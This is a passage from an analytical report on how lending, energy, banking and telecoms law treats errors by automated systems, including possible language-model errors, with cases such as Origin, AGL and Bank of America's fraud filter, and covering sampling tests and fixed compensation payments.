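Courts have read this defence and similar ones narrowly. The North Carolina decision *Lowery v. Finance America Corporation* limited it to clerical errors, mistakes in arithmetic and the like. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that a similar defence in the debt-collection statute does not cover mistakes about what that statute requires. A programming mistake is not a sufficient excuse either. A federal judge in Connecticut refused a law firm the debt-collection defence because the firm had no proper procedures to prevent such a mistake, and awarded the debtor $500.

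According to PolicyRisk, a lender can also avoid liability under the Act by correcting its own error within 60 days of discovering it, before the borrower sues or complains in writing. It must tell the borrower and adjust the account. The U.S. Code (2011) requires that the borrower pay no more than the disclosed amount or the equivalent of the disclosed rate, whichever is lower. A lender that relies on the bona fide error defence instead need not adjust the account, so the borrower may get nothing.

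### Could a language model's false statement qualify?

The defence covers only violations of the Truth in Lending Act. It could help a lender that uses a language model to fill in loan disclosures. A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy would face the general ban on deception, which has no such defence.

Lenders can reasonably argue that the wording covers model errors, because the statute's open-ended list of examples includes computer malfunction and programming. Borrowers might reply that a lender knows its model will sometimes be wrong and so accepts the errors in advance. But lenders also know that clerks sometimes mistype figures, and the statute still lists clerical errors.

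Borrowers could also argue that a model has not malfunctioned when it writes a wrong figure, because it chose words by probability, as designed. A court could accept this and still treat the result as a bona fide error, since the list of such errors is not exhaustive.

The requirement for reasonable procedures is a greater obstacle. An ordinary program can calculate an APR from the loan terms and give the same answer every time. If a lender lets a language model write the figure and does not check it against such a program, a court could easily find that its procedures were not reasonable. The lender would be in a much better position if the program did the arithmetic, the model only placed the result in the document, and a second program compared the two. If the model made an error in one of every 1,000 documents and that check caught 95 per cent of them, borrowers would still receive five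 wrong disclosures in 100,000 loans, but the lender could produce records of how each one got through.

The exclusion for legal judgment would matter most where the model decides how to classify a fee. A model that copies $204 as $240 makes a clerical error, but one that leaves a courier fee out of the finance charge makes the same kind of mistake as AIB. The lender might call this a software fault because no lawyer was involved, but if courts accepted that, any lender could avoid the exclusion by leaving legal questions to software. The defence would therefore probably cover only some of a model's errors, and a lender could not rely on it for the model as a whole.

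### Checking lending records by sample

Tolerances and defences apply to one loan at a time, but American examiners check the records that lenders keep under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act by acceptance sampling, the method energy regulators use to decide whether a batch of meters may stay in service. The Act requires many lenders to keep a register of mortgage applications, with details such as the loan amount, the applicant's race and the lender's decision. Examiners use the registers to look for discrimination, and local officials and community groups use the data to study housing.

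Under guidelines from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2017), a joint body of US banking regulators, examiners compare a random sample of entries with the loan files.

| Entries in the register | Full sample | Files read first | Errors in one field that lead to a second stage | Errors in one field that fail the test | Failing number as a share of the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
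| 25–50 | 30 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 10.0 per cent |
| 51–100 | 30 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 10.0 per cent |
| 101–130 | 47 | 29 | 2 | 3 | 6.4 per cent |
| 131–190 | 56 | 29 | 2 | 3 | 5.4 per cent |
| 191–500 | 59 | 30 | 2 | 3 | 5.1 per cent |
| 501–100,000 | 79 | 35 | 2 | 4 | 5.1 per cent |
| 100,001 or more | 159 | 61 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 per cent |

When a lender's register has 10,000 entries, examiners select 79 and check 35 of them first. If no data field has more than one error, they may stop. If any field has two or more, they check the other 44, covering at least every field in which they have already found an error. If a field has four or more errors across all 79, the lender must correct that field throughout the register and resubmit it.

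Examiners ignore certain small differences when they count errors, such as three days or less in an application date and $1,000 or less in a loan amount. Even when a sample passes, examiners may order a correction if the lender has recorded withdrawn applications as refusals often enough to hide discrimination or falsely suggest it. They may also require better procedures to stop an error from recurring, even if it was within the tolerance.

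Banking Exchange's *Parsing CFPB's HMDA resubmission guidelines* describes an earlier standard under which a lender with fewer than 100,000 entries failed if 5 per cent of sampled entries had an error in the same field, or if 10 per cent had an error in any field. The regulators dropped the second test when the number of fields grew. If a register has 40 fields and each is independently wrong in 0.5 per cent of entries, about 18 per cent of entries contain an error. Likewise, a chatbot has more chances to make an error in a long conversation than in a short one.

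The guidelines appear to be still in force. As of August 2026, the Federal Reserve published its 2017 letter adopting them without marking it as superseded.

### The chance of passing

Whether a lender passes depends partly on which files are sampled. Suppose a lender in the 501–100,000 row has a true error rate of 5 per cent in one field, and each sampled entry is an independent draw. The chance of no errors in the first 35 files is 0.95^35, or 16.6 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is 30.6 per cent, so the lender passes at the first stage 47.2 per cent of the time. It can also pass at the second stage if it has two errors in the first 35 files and at most one in the next 44, or three in the first 35 and none in the next 44.

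| True error rate in the field | Passes at the first stage | Passes at the second stage | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 95.2 per cent | 4.3 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 47.2 per cent | 11.2 per cent | 58.4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 12.2 per cent | 1.3 per cent | 13.5 per cent |

Stopping early saves work but lets more bad registers through. If examiners always read all 79 files, the chances of passing would be 99.2, 43.8 and 3.8 per cent.

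A lender with an error rate of 1 per cent in a field has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing the test for that field and having to recheck it across its whole register. A lender with an error rate of 10 per cent has a 13.5 per cent chance of passing, which puts the people who rely on the data at risk, including applicants whose unfair treatment the errors may conceal. The test for a single field therefore protects careful lenders better than it protects users of the data. But a lender with an error rate of 1 per cent in each of 20 independent fields has a little over a one in ten chance of failing at least one of them.

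For the largest lenders, examiners check 159 files, and the failing number is still four. A lender with a 5 per cent error rate then passes only about 19 per cent of the time, while one with a 1 per cent error rate fails about 4 per cent of the time. The reliability of a random sample depends mainly on how many files examiners read, rather than the share of the register. A regulator checking a million chatbot conversations could likewise learn a good deal from a few hundred.

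Sampling is poor at detecting errors concentrated in one place. If one branch handles 1 per cent of applications and gets every date wrong, a random sample of 79 applications will include none from that branch about 45 per cent of the time. The guidelines let examiners sample different data systems separately or choose the riskiest systems, which helps if they know where to look.

Passing or failing the sampled check determines only whether the lender must correct its register, not whether it broke the law. Under the regulation that implements the Act, an unintentional error in recording data is not a violation if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. A pass also does not correct errors in entries that examiners never read. In a register of 10,000 entries with a 5 per cent error rate in one field, nearly 500 errors can remain in that field. If the entries were chatbot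 answers, each wrong answer could give a customer a claim.

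## Automated decisions about individual customers: Origin Energy, Bank of America and call blocking

Compliance with the American lending rules depends on whether a figure is right and, if not, how far off it is. Other rules require a firm to consider a customer's circumstances before making a decision about them, and a firm that skips this step breaks the rule even if its decision is good. Origin Energy, Australia's largest energy retailer, and Bank of America both replaced individual consideration with software, and the outcome of neither case depended on how often the software was wrong. American phone companies may let software decide which calls to block, and the law excuses some wrong blocks because it requires only a sound filter and quick correction.

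### Origin's payment plans

An Australian energy retailer must have and follow a hardship policy for customers who cannot pay their bills. When it sets up a payment plan, it must consider the customer's capacity to pay, debt, and likely energy use over the next 12 months. Cutting off supply should be a last resort.

Between 2018 and 2021 Origin automated parts of its hardship programme. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Origin Energy Electricity Ltd* (2022) describes three processes:

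- If a customer's energy use had risen and the instalments needed a modest increase, Origin sent a text message asking the customer to call if the new amount was not affordable. If no call came within three days, the software cancelled the old plan and started one with higher instalments. This happened 4,462 times, to 4,183 customers.
- If a customer paid less than 90 per cent of an instalment and did not make it up within four business days, the software cancelled the plan. If this was the customer's first cancellation in 12 months, it set up a new plan on the same terms. This happened 105,905 times, to 87,506 customers.
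- If the instalments needed a larger increase, Origin tried to telephone and then sent a letter or email. If the customer did not respond within ten days, the software cancelled the plan, even if the customer was still paying. This happened 12,870 times, to 11,959 customers.

Origin admitted that the first two processes set up plans without regard to customers' capacity to pay. The second is the hardest to defend, because a missed instalment is a reason to think the plan is too expensive, yet the software renewed it unchanged. The renewal also brought the customer closer to disconnection. A retailer may generally disconnect a customer in difficulty only after offering two payment plans within 12 months, and the renewal counted as the second. The third process broke Origin's own policy, which for most plans did not include failure to reply as a reason for a customer to lose the plan.

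The Australian Energy Regulator (AER, 2022) reported that Origin admitted more than 100,000 breaches affecting over 90,000 customers in four states and territories. It learned of the problem from the energy ombudsman schemes in South Australia and New South Wales, which had received individual complaints.

Origin had a duty to consider whether each customer could pay, and its software never did. That was a breach even for customers who could afford their automatic plans, as many presumably could, and for those who kept their supply. At least 66 of the affected customers, or about 0.07 per cent, later lost theirs. If only disconnections counted as errors, Origin could have described its system as more than 99.9 per cent accurate.

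Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the fault either, because the mistake was in the specification. The software did what its designers intended, so a test of whether it followed the specification would have found nothing wrong. Jonathan Briskin, the executive in charge of Origin's retail business, told the court he had believed the system complied with the law.

### One sum for more than 100,000 breaches

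Until 28 January 2021, the maximum penalty was A$100,000 for each breach, plus up to A$10,000 for each day it continued. After that date, the maximum for a company of Origin's size was 10 per cent of annual turnover, or about A$1.4 billion, for each breach. Even at the older rate, 100,000 breaches would carry a maximum penalty of A$10 billion.

Justice Moshinsky did not start from that figure because he followed an earlier ruling that, when there are very many breaches, there may be "no meaningful maximum penalty" and the court should look for a sum that fits the conduct. He accepted that Origin's breaches formed three courses of conduct, one for each automated process. Grouping breaches by common cause keeps a court from punishing the same failing thousands of times. He then asked whether the proposed sum would deter Origin and other retailers, given how serious the conduct was, how long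 it had lasted, the harm it caused, and what Origin had done to put things right.

The AER and Origin had agreed on a penalty of A$17 million and asked the court to approve it, which it did not have to do. At the first hearing, Justice Moshinsky asked for more evidence about how a programme designed for people in hardship had come to break the hardship rules, which he found "surprising and troubling". He approved the penalty after Briskin explained how this had happened.

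Spread over more than 100,000 breaches, A$17 million is less than A$170 each. Of that sum, A$14.6 million was for the automated processes, or about A$118 for each time the software acted. The other A$2.4 million was for Origin's treatment of 18 individual customers, seven of whom it had wrongly disconnected, on 11 occasions in all. That is about A$133,000 a customer, roughly 800 times the figure for a customer affected only by the software.

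The court also ordered Origin to run a compliance and training programme for three years, with a yearly review by an independent expert approved by the AER. Before disconnecting any customer in difficulty, staff must complete several checks, including whether the customer has received two proper offers of a payment plan. A compliance officer reports to the board every year, and the regulator gets a copy. The penalty went to the government. As redress, Origin said it was arranging to pay A$800 to each affected customer whose supply it had later cut off, to pay the 18 customers A$800 for each wrongful disconnection, and to waive their energy debts.

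### AGL and the meaning of "overcharged"

AGL, another large Australian retailer, had customers who paid their bills through Centrepay, a government service that deducts instalments from welfare payments. When 483 of them left AGL, the deductions continued. AGL's agreement with the government agency required it to cancel the deductions within three business days, but it did not. Every evening its software credited the incoming money to accounts that were closed or inactive and owed nothing.

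The total was A$468,310, or nearly A$1,000 a customer. The energy rules require a retailer that has overcharged a customer to tell the customer and repay the money. The AER alleged two breaches for each deduction of A$50 or more, one for not telling the customer and one for not repaying, and a single breach for each smaller deduction. By this count, a customer who lost 53 payments of A$50 and one of A$28.57 would account for 107 breaches. The whole case came to 16,156 alleged breaches.

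In December 2024 Justice Downes of the Federal Court of Australia ordered AGL to pay A$25 million (*Australian Energy Regulator v AGL Retail Energy Limited (Relief Hearing)*, 2024). The regulator had asked for A$40 million to A$45 million, and AGL had suggested A$5 million. Both sides agreed that the theoretical maximum, about A$1.65 billion, was too high to be a useful guide.

AGL argued that its conduct was "not large scale". The affected customers were about 1 per cent of those using Centrepay, and the company handled payments for about 25 million bills a year. The judge replied that the correct perspective was that of each customer who had lost part of a welfare payment. She also considered the conduct more serious because more than 40,000 Centrepay customers a year passed through the same system, and any who left AGL would probably have lost money too. The government's 2013 warning to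 AGL about the same problem also counted against it. The company had introduced a manual check, then dropped it in January 2016 for reasons it could not explain.

Comparing the AGL figure with two penalties against Origin shows that the size of a penalty only loosely follows the number of customers affected. The Essential Services Commission's *Origin penalised $17.6 million for failings affecting over 650,000 customers* (2025) reports the later Origin case, which fell under the state of Victoria's separate energy rules. Most of those customers had received bills that did not properly tell them whether they were on Origin's best offer.

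| Case | Penalty | Customers | Penalty per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin, automated payment plans (2022) | A$14.6 million | more than 90,000 | less than A$163 |
| Origin, individual cases (2022) | A$2.4 million | 18 | about A$133,000 |
| AGL, Centrepay deductions (2024, later set aside) | A$25 million | 483 | about A$52,000 |
| Origin, Victoria (2025) | A$17.6 million | 668,750 | about A$26 |

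The number of customers varies by a factor of more than 1,000 across the three proceedings, while the total penalty varies by a factor of about 1.5. The courts seem to have considered mainly how large a penalty a company of that size would notice. Three cases under different rules are limited evidence, but they suggest that a firm cannot predict its fine by multiplying its error rate by its number of conversations, and that halving the number of affected customers would not have halved the fine.

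On 19 August 2026, three appeal judges set aside the AGL penalty in the Federal Court of Australia's *AGL Retail Energy Limited v Australian Energy Regulator* (2026). They held that a retailer "overcharges" a customer only if it asserts a right to be paid more than it is owed, usually by sending a bill. AGL had sent final bills for the right amounts and demanded nothing more. It had received money it was not owed and recorded it as a credit to the customer.

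The appeal judges rejected Justice Downes's view that this reading would leave an absurd gap, with no energy rule covering a retailer that kept a former customer's money. The overcharging rule sits among rules about billing, and one of its remedies is to credit the customer's "next bill", which is possible only if the retailer is still sending bills. Breaking the rule can lead to a civil penalty, and the judges thought Parliament could sensibly reserve that for retailers that demand too much, leaving mere overpayments to the retailer's contracts and the general law. AGL accepted that it would be an overcharge if a customer phoned to pay a A$50 bill and the retailer took A$500 by mistake. An AI agent that debits the wrong amount would therefore probably break the rule, while one that fails to stop an old payment might not.

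The judges also overturned the finding that AGL had failed to monitor its own compliance. AGL accepted that it had no adequate system for spotting money building up in inactive accounts. But the AER had based the allegation entirely on the overcharging rule, so without any overcharging the allegation failed. The judges added that a retailer can in principle breach the monitoring duty without breaking another rule, so a regulator might succeed with a case framed differently.

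The court ordered the AER to repay the A$25 million with interest, leaving AGL with no finding of breach and no penalty. It did not need to decide whether Justice Downes had calculated the penalty correctly, so it did not rule on her answer to the 1 per cent argument. AGL had already refunded the former customers it could reach, without interest, between September 2020 and July 2022.

A count of 16,156 breaches is less secure when every breach has the same cause. One piece of software treated every AGL deduction in the same way, so the whole count depended on the meaning of one word. If AGL's staff had made 16,156 separate mistakes, a court could have upheld some of the breaches and rejected others. The AER says it is now considering how the ruling affects a similar case that it began against four Origin companies in December 2025.

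### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid debit cards that 12 American states used to pay unemployment benefits. Thieves stole money from some of the accounts, and the number of cardholders reporting unauthorized transactions rose sharply in the summer of 2020.

American law requires a bank that receives such a report to investigate in good faith, at least by reviewing its own records. The bank may not reject the claim without a reasonable basis for believing that the account was correct. It normally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime.

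Until late September 2020, Bank of America's investigators could compare the place of the transaction with the customer's home and habits, look at footage from cash machines, and contact the customer. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), if a report met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, rejected the claim, and froze the account. By June 2021 it had decided about 188,000 reports this way without looking at anything else.

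The filter was meant to catch false claims, but it also caught genuine victims of theft. Customers with frozen accounts could not spend the benefits on their cards or receive new payments, sometimes for months. Some missed bills, and some lost their cars or homes. The bank generally told customers in California to prove their identity to the state benefits agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1 per cent of its incoming calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter. The bank also ran the filter over more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

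In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that deciding whether a claim was fraudulent would require a detailed review of the account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". This is the usual commercial reason for automating a decision, but the CFPB did not accept it, and the statute has no exception for banks that receive more reports than they can review.

The CFPB gave no figure for how often the filter was wrong, and it did not need one to establish a failure to investigate. If a bank lets a filter decide all 100,000 reports it receives, and the filter wrongly refuses 1,000 customers, the bank has still failed to investigate every report.

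The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and had to pay the CFPB a penalty of US$100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, imposed another US$125 million the same day. The two penalties come to about US$1,200 for each of the 188,000 reports, although they also covered other failings, such as waits of nearly two hours to report a theft by phone. The bank also had to refund the wrongly rejected transactions and pay customers a lump sum for the harm caused by losing access to their accounts. Customers who had lost more could ask an independent administrator to review their case.

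The order forbade the bank to reject a claim or freeze one of these accounts "solely" because of a filter's result, and required it to consider all the relevant information. The bank could still use the filter to decide which claims to look at first.

### What has happened to the orders

The OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026, according to Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026). The CFPB's order was to last at least five years, until July 2027, and appears to still be in force, since the CFPB's case page listed no termination in June 2026. However, the agency has ended a similar order early. In September 2025, its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) released U.S. Bank from a December 2023 order about that bank's prepaid benefit cards.

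Ending an order lifts the special conditions on one bank but leaves the statute unchanged. A bank that let a filter decide such claims would still be breaking the law, though a federal regulator might be slower to act.

### Call blocking

The filters that phone companies use to block fraudulent or unwanted calls also sometimes make mistakes, and may block a pharmacy's call about a prescription. Phone companies normally have a duty to connect calls, so each wrongly blocked call could in principle be a breach. In 2019 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to create a safe harbour for companies that block calls by mistake, which it did in 2020.

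The company that delivers calls to the customer is not liable under the Communications Act or the FCC's rules for blocking a call if it meets these conditions:

1. It uses reasonable analytics designed to identify unwanted calls. The FCC has given examples of what the software may look for, such as sudden bursts of calls or very short average calls.
2. The analytics take account of caller ID authentication, a technical check on whether the caller is entitled to use the number displayed, where this is available.
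3. Customers can opt out of the blocking and have enough information to decide.
4. The company applies the analytics without discriminating between callers or favouring itself over competitors.
5. Customers pay no separate charge for the blocking.
6. Callers can complain free of charge through a contact point on the company's website. The company must resolve disputes within a reasonable time, send an update within 24 hours, and promptly stop blocking a number if it finds that it made a mistake.

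Calls to the 911 emergency number are outside the safe harbour, and a company must never block them.

The FCC set no maximum rate for wrongly blocked calls, whereas the safe harbour for abandoned calls has a limit of three per cent. If a company's filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of seven million wanted calls, it blocks 7,000 of them. Under the safe harbour for call blocking, none of these is a breach. The rate is still relevant, because a company whose filter blocked one wanted call in ten would find it hard to show that its analytics were reasonable.

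In December 2020 the FCC added a second safe harbour, with stricter conditions, for companies that block calls without letting customers opt out. The calls must fit a pattern that is highly likely to be illegal, and people must oversee the blocking. The company must stop blocking as soon as it knows that the calls are probably lawful.

Both safe harbours appear to have lasted into 2026. The FCC's later changes have mostly required phone companies to block more calls and to tell callers more clearly when analytics have blocked their calls.

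### When a low error rate helps

The bank and the phone company differ partly in how much harm their errors can cause. A pharmacy whose call is blocked can try another number, write to the patient, or complain and have the block removed. A jobless customer with a frozen card may have no other money. But the wording of the law matters more. The phone company must filter sensibly, so evidence that its filter is accurate bears directly on whether it has complied. The bank must investigate each report, and its filter's average accuracy does not show that it investigated any of them.

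The dates in the CFPB's findings fit this distinction. In March 2021 Bank of America stopped freezing accounts and began blocking cards instead. Customers could lift a block by proving their identity directly to the bank, which was closer to the quick correction the FCC expects of phone companies. The period for which the CFPB found the automatic rejections and freezes in California unfair ends the day before this change. Easier correction is relevant to unfairness because the agency must weigh a practice's harm against its benefits and ask whether customers could reasonably have avoided the harm. The finding that the bank failed to investigate covers a longer period, until 8 June 2021, when the bank stopped letting the filter decide claims alone.

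An automated process can consider customers individually without a conversation with staff. While the case was still before the court, Origin redesigned its process so that it sets up a plan only after discussing the customer's circumstances, unless the customer is eligible to choose their own instalment on a website and confirms that they can afford it. The website is automated, but the customer's capacity to pay now affects the result.

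Unlike a filter with three indicators, a language model could read the whole account history, ask the customer about income and rent, and propose an instalment that reflects the answers. The Australian rule requires the retailer to consider the customer's capacity to pay, and nothing in the Origin judgment suggests that only a person can do this. The CFPB's order is less clear, because a bank might argue that a model which weighs all the evidence is not an "automated fraud filter", and the agency might disagree.

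The duty requires the retailer to take account of the customer's means. If a court accepted that a model can do this, a retailer whose model did so but still set the instalment slightly too high would not necessarily have breached the duty. The retailer would need evidence that the model had used what the customer said. It could take a sample of past cases, lower the customer's stated income in each, and check that the proposed instalment falls. If the model ignored the customer's income in one case in 100, the retailer would have breached its duty to that customer, even if the instalment turned out to be affordable.

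## Meters, phone bills and missed appointments: sampled accuracy and fixed payments per failure

The American safe harbour for call blocking protects phone companies that filter sensibly and correct their mistakes. British rules for household utilities also allow for mistakes, but they deal with the firm's system and the individual customer separately. A type of electricity meter can stay in use because a sample passed a test, but any customer who doubts their meter can still have it checked.

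### How wrong a meter may be

*The Meters (Certification) Regulations 1998* allow an electricity meter to read up to 2.5 per cent high or 3.5 per cent low. A household that uses £1,000 of electricity in a year can lawfully receive a bill for anything between £965 and £1,025. A meter that reads 2 per cent high is legally accurate, so the household has no claim to the extra £20.

These margins cover meters approved under the older British rules. Newer meters, which manufacturers have sold under European-derived rules since October 2006, belong to accuracy classes. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook* (2024) gives these limits for testing single-phase meters, the usual kind in homes:

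| Class of meter | Limit at 1 amp | Limit at 20 amps and at the maximum current |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 per cent either way | 2.0 per cent either way |
| B | 1.5 per cent either way | 1.0 per cent either way |
| C | 1.0 per cent either way | 0.5 per cent either way |

For gas meters the limit is 3 per cent either way, or 1 per cent in the stricter of two classes.

The Electricity Act 1989 requires suppliers to keep the meters they provide registering correctly "at all times" (in the paragraph headed *Meters to be kept in proper order*). Nobody can check millions of meters continuously, so the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the government body responsible for meter accuracy, tests samples.

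### Judging 100,000 meters from 150

OPSS treats meters of the same make, model, rating and year of manufacture as one population. Electricity meters come up for testing every six years and gas meters every three, because gas meters are more likely to change in accuracy with age. The sample ranges from 50 meters, for a population of up to 3,200, to 200 for a population above 150,000. Each supplier that uses the type sends a share of the sample to an approved laboratory. Suppliers may send meters they have already taken out of homes, which spares customers a visit, but those meters may not be typical of the ones still in use.

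The examiners of American lending records count the wrong entries in a sample, whereas OPSS uses the size of each meter's error. For each test load it calculates the average error, m, and the standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the errors spread. If U is the upper limit and L the lower limit, the population passes when

(U − m) / s ≥ k and (m − L) / s ≥ k

The value of k depends on the sample size and is 1.70 for 150 meters, so both limits must lie at least 1.70 standard deviations from the average error.

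Suppose a sample of 150 from a population of 100,000 Class A meters reads 0.5 per cent high on average at 20 amps, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The upper limit of 2 per cent is 1.5 points above the average, or 1.88 standard deviations, so the population passes. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the limit would be 1.67 standard deviations above the average and the population would fail. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 3.0 per cent of the meters read more than 2 per cent high in the first case and about 4.8 per cent in the second.

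OPSS can therefore pass a population in which about 3,000 meters are over the limit. It derives k from a target of 2.5 per cent of meters outside the limits, but makes the sample test more lenient than that target so that a population at the target rarely fails by chance.

OPSS may also exclude up to three outliers, meters with an error of more than twice the limit, from a sample of 150. This makes sense for judging a type of meter, because a single broken one could inflate the standard deviation and cause thousands of sound meters to fail. But it also excludes the most harmful errors from the calculation.

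If a population of meters fails, OPSS normally tests a second sample of the same size in the same year. After a final failure, suppliers have two years to replace the meters, and OPSS can allow more time if there are many. Meanwhile, some customers will still be billed from the failed meters.

A supplier can instead choose to keep 95 per cent of its meters, across all types, within the limits. This permits averaging across customers. If 1 per cent of a supplier's 900,000 good meters and 8 per cent of its 100,000 poor ones are outside the limits, 98.3 per cent of the total are within them, and the supplier need not replace the poor type. But suppliers must remove any type whose sample suggests that 10 per cent or more are outside the limits. The industry could not agree on the 10 per cent figure, which is still in square brackets in the 2024 handbook.

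Passing the test helps a supplier show that it has met its duty under the Electricity Act, but OPSS says the supplier is still legally obliged to keep each meter accurate. The supplier of the 100,000 meters would therefore still be responsible for the 3,000 inaccurate ones, although neither it nor OPSS would know which they are.

### When a customer's own meter is wrong

A customer who doubts a meter and is unhappy with the supplier's answer has a right to an independent test. According to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Electricity meters*, an examiner first checks the meter at the customer's home. The supplier then installs a replacement, and the examiner takes the old meter to a laboratory. If the meter is outside the legal limits, the examiner reports by how much and, where possible, for how long. The supplier may have to compensate the customer for over-billing. If the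 meter was running slow, the customer may have to agree a plan to pay the difference.

The test is free, but the supplier may charge for organising it if the meter proves accurate, as the vast majority of those tested in 2021 did. The possible charge probably deters some customers whose meters are faulty, because a household can hardly tell from its bills that a meter reads 4 per cent high. Sampling is the main protection for households that never suspect a fault.

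### Phone bills

Ofcom requires every communications provider to bill accurately. Larger providers must also have an independent approval body check their metering and billing systems. Ofcom raised the turnover threshold for these checks from £40 million to £55 million when it extended the scheme from telephone services to internet access. Ofcom's *Metering and billing* lists three bodies that approve and audit the systems, and the scheme appears to still be in force.

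The technical standard for the scheme, Ofcom's *Metering and Billing Direction*, covers matters such as whether the system charges the correct tariffs. Ofcom explained in 2013 that the Direction also sets maximum error rates, called tolerance limits. These work differently from the tolerance for a meter. A meter that reads 2 per cent high counts as accurate, but a phone bill with one wrong charge is still wrong, even if the company's error rate is within the limit.

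In its *Review of the Metering and Billing Direction*, Ofcom proposed dropping the limits for business customers who spent more than £50,000 a year, because evidence from providers and approval bodies suggested that the volume of traffic made the limits unachievable. It also proposed taking wholesale services out of the scheme, partly because providers that buy from one another have the motive and, unlike most households, the means to check their bills.

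A provider that stays within the limit on overcharging must still put each overcharge right, just as a bank with a low fraud rate must still refund stolen money. The limit tests the system as a whole, while what each customer owes depends on the contract and the tariff. The Direction therefore gives customers who suspect an overcharge a way to have it investigated, and sets out the remedial action that the provider must take.

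Refunds do not prevent a fine either. The law firm DKLM describes a broadband, phone and pay-TV company that miscalculated the charges for leaving a contract early. Over 11 months it overcharged more than 80,000 customers by almost £2.8 million, or about £35 each. It refunded nearly all of them and gave over £66,000 to charity on behalf of customers it could not trace or who were owed less than £1. The company made no financial gain, but Ofcom found failings in its procedures and fined it £7 million.

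An approved system can also overcharge for a long time. According to the trade blog Commsrisk, the mobile company O2 overcharged customers throughout a period when the approval body TÜV SÜD BABT was auditing its billing. The scheme was of some use, since the auditor notified Ofcom about O2's system in June 2019. But the blog argues that such auditors have no independent data to check what their clients tell them. Meter testing is different because a laboratory measures the meter itself with calibrated equipment.

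Energy bills can be wrong even when every meter is accurate. Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator for Great Britain, announced that ten suppliers had paid £7 million in refunds and compensation to more than 34,000 customers, an average of about £200 each. At various times between January 2019 and September 2024, the suppliers had overcharged some households that had more than one electricity meter point. Testing a sample of meters could not have revealed the overcharging. Ofgem secured the payments after reviewing the suppliers' compliance.

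### £40 for each failure

Ofgem has fixed the amount of redress in advance for some failures of service. *Reviewing the Supplier Guaranteed Standards of Performance (GSOP)* (Ofgem, 2025) explains that the guaranteed standards are minimum standards, and that suppliers who fail to meet them must pay the affected customer automatically. The customer does not have to show that the supplier was careless or that the failure cost any money.

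The payment is £40. Ben_OVO's *Guaranteed Standards of Performance (GSOP) compensation* (2026), a customer guide from the supplier OVO, says the supplier must pay within ten working days and owes another £40 if it pays late. British Gas' *Standards of Performance*, written for very small businesses, lists failures that can lead to a payment, such as missing an appointment, arriving late, or giving less than one day's notice of a change.

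In January 2026 Ofgem decided to add standards for smart meters. According to the supplier Outfox Energy, from 23 February a supplier owes £40 if it cannot offer a first installation appointment within six weeks, or if an installation fails because of a fault within its control. Ofgem's *Smart meter Guaranteed Standards* (2026) also covers suppliers with no efficient plan for fixing a problem a customer has reported.

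A Bristol Energy guide with figures for 2019/20 listed exemptions for severe weather, strikes, other third-party actions beyond the company's control, and customers who were out when the engineer called. A supplier can therefore avoid the payment by showing that the cause was outside its control, but not by showing that it took reasonable care.

The payments are automatic, which matters because few customers would know to claim them. Interviews with household customers for Ofgem's *Energy consumer experiences of customer service standards* found low awareness of the guaranteed standards, although participants widely agreed that compensation was important. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, had to bring a claim against Air Canada.

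E.ON Next, a large supplier, publishes its results for gas appointments:

| Quarter of 2025 | Appointments | Failures | Share that failed | Paid to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 162,263 | 8,480 | 5.23 per cent | £339,200 |
| Second | 137,411 | 5,759 | 4.19 per cent | £230,360 |

Each failure cost E.ON Next a fixed £40. In the first quarter, these payments averaged about £2.09 across all appointments. If preventing every failure would have cost £3 an appointment, then on these figures alone it was cheaper to pay for the failures. A fixed payment compensates the customer, but how much it reduces the failure rate depends on whether it is high enough.

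### Percentages for the whole system

An overall standard limits the failure rate directly by setting a percentage that a supplier must achieve across all its customers. Individual customers receive nothing if the supplier falls short, and Bristol Energy told customers that its compensation scheme did not cover these standards. It is unclear whether energy suppliers still have to meet any overall standards. Ofgem opened a review of suppliers' standards in November 2025, but it is about the guaranteed ones.

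E.ON Next's figures show how an overall percentage standard differs from fixed payments per failure. If an overall standard of 95 per cent had applied to gas appointments, the company would have missed it in the first quarter, with 94.8 per cent, and met it in the second, with 95.8 per cent. But 5,759 appointments still went wrong in the second quarter, and the customers affected would have had no redress if the percentage standard had been the only one. With only fixed payments, nobody would have told the company that its first-quarter failure rate of 5.23 per cent was too high.

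Fixed payments also help when errors repeatedly affect the same people, as silent calls did. A household that has three missed appointments is due £120.

### Errors by suppliers' AI tools

Ofgem has given AI tools no error allowance. It warned suppliers in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) that using AI "does not excuse or mitigate breach" of their obligations, and repeated the warning in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026). Ofgem can fine a supplier that breaks its licence conditions up to 10 per cent of turnover and order it to compensate customers.

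Ofgem gives this warning while accepting that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and that it may be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component is. It therefore concentrates on the people and systems around the model. A supplier that uses AI in customer service should assess the risks, monitor the results, train staff to notice unfair treatment and give customers access to redress. Ofgem recognises that a poorly implemented tool could give customers inaccurate information.

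The guidance also tells suppliers to reduce the risk to a "tolerable level", and leaves each organisation to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. Reaching that level does not protect a supplier if an error breaks a consumer rule, and the same is true of the acceptable remaining risk in the EU AI Act.

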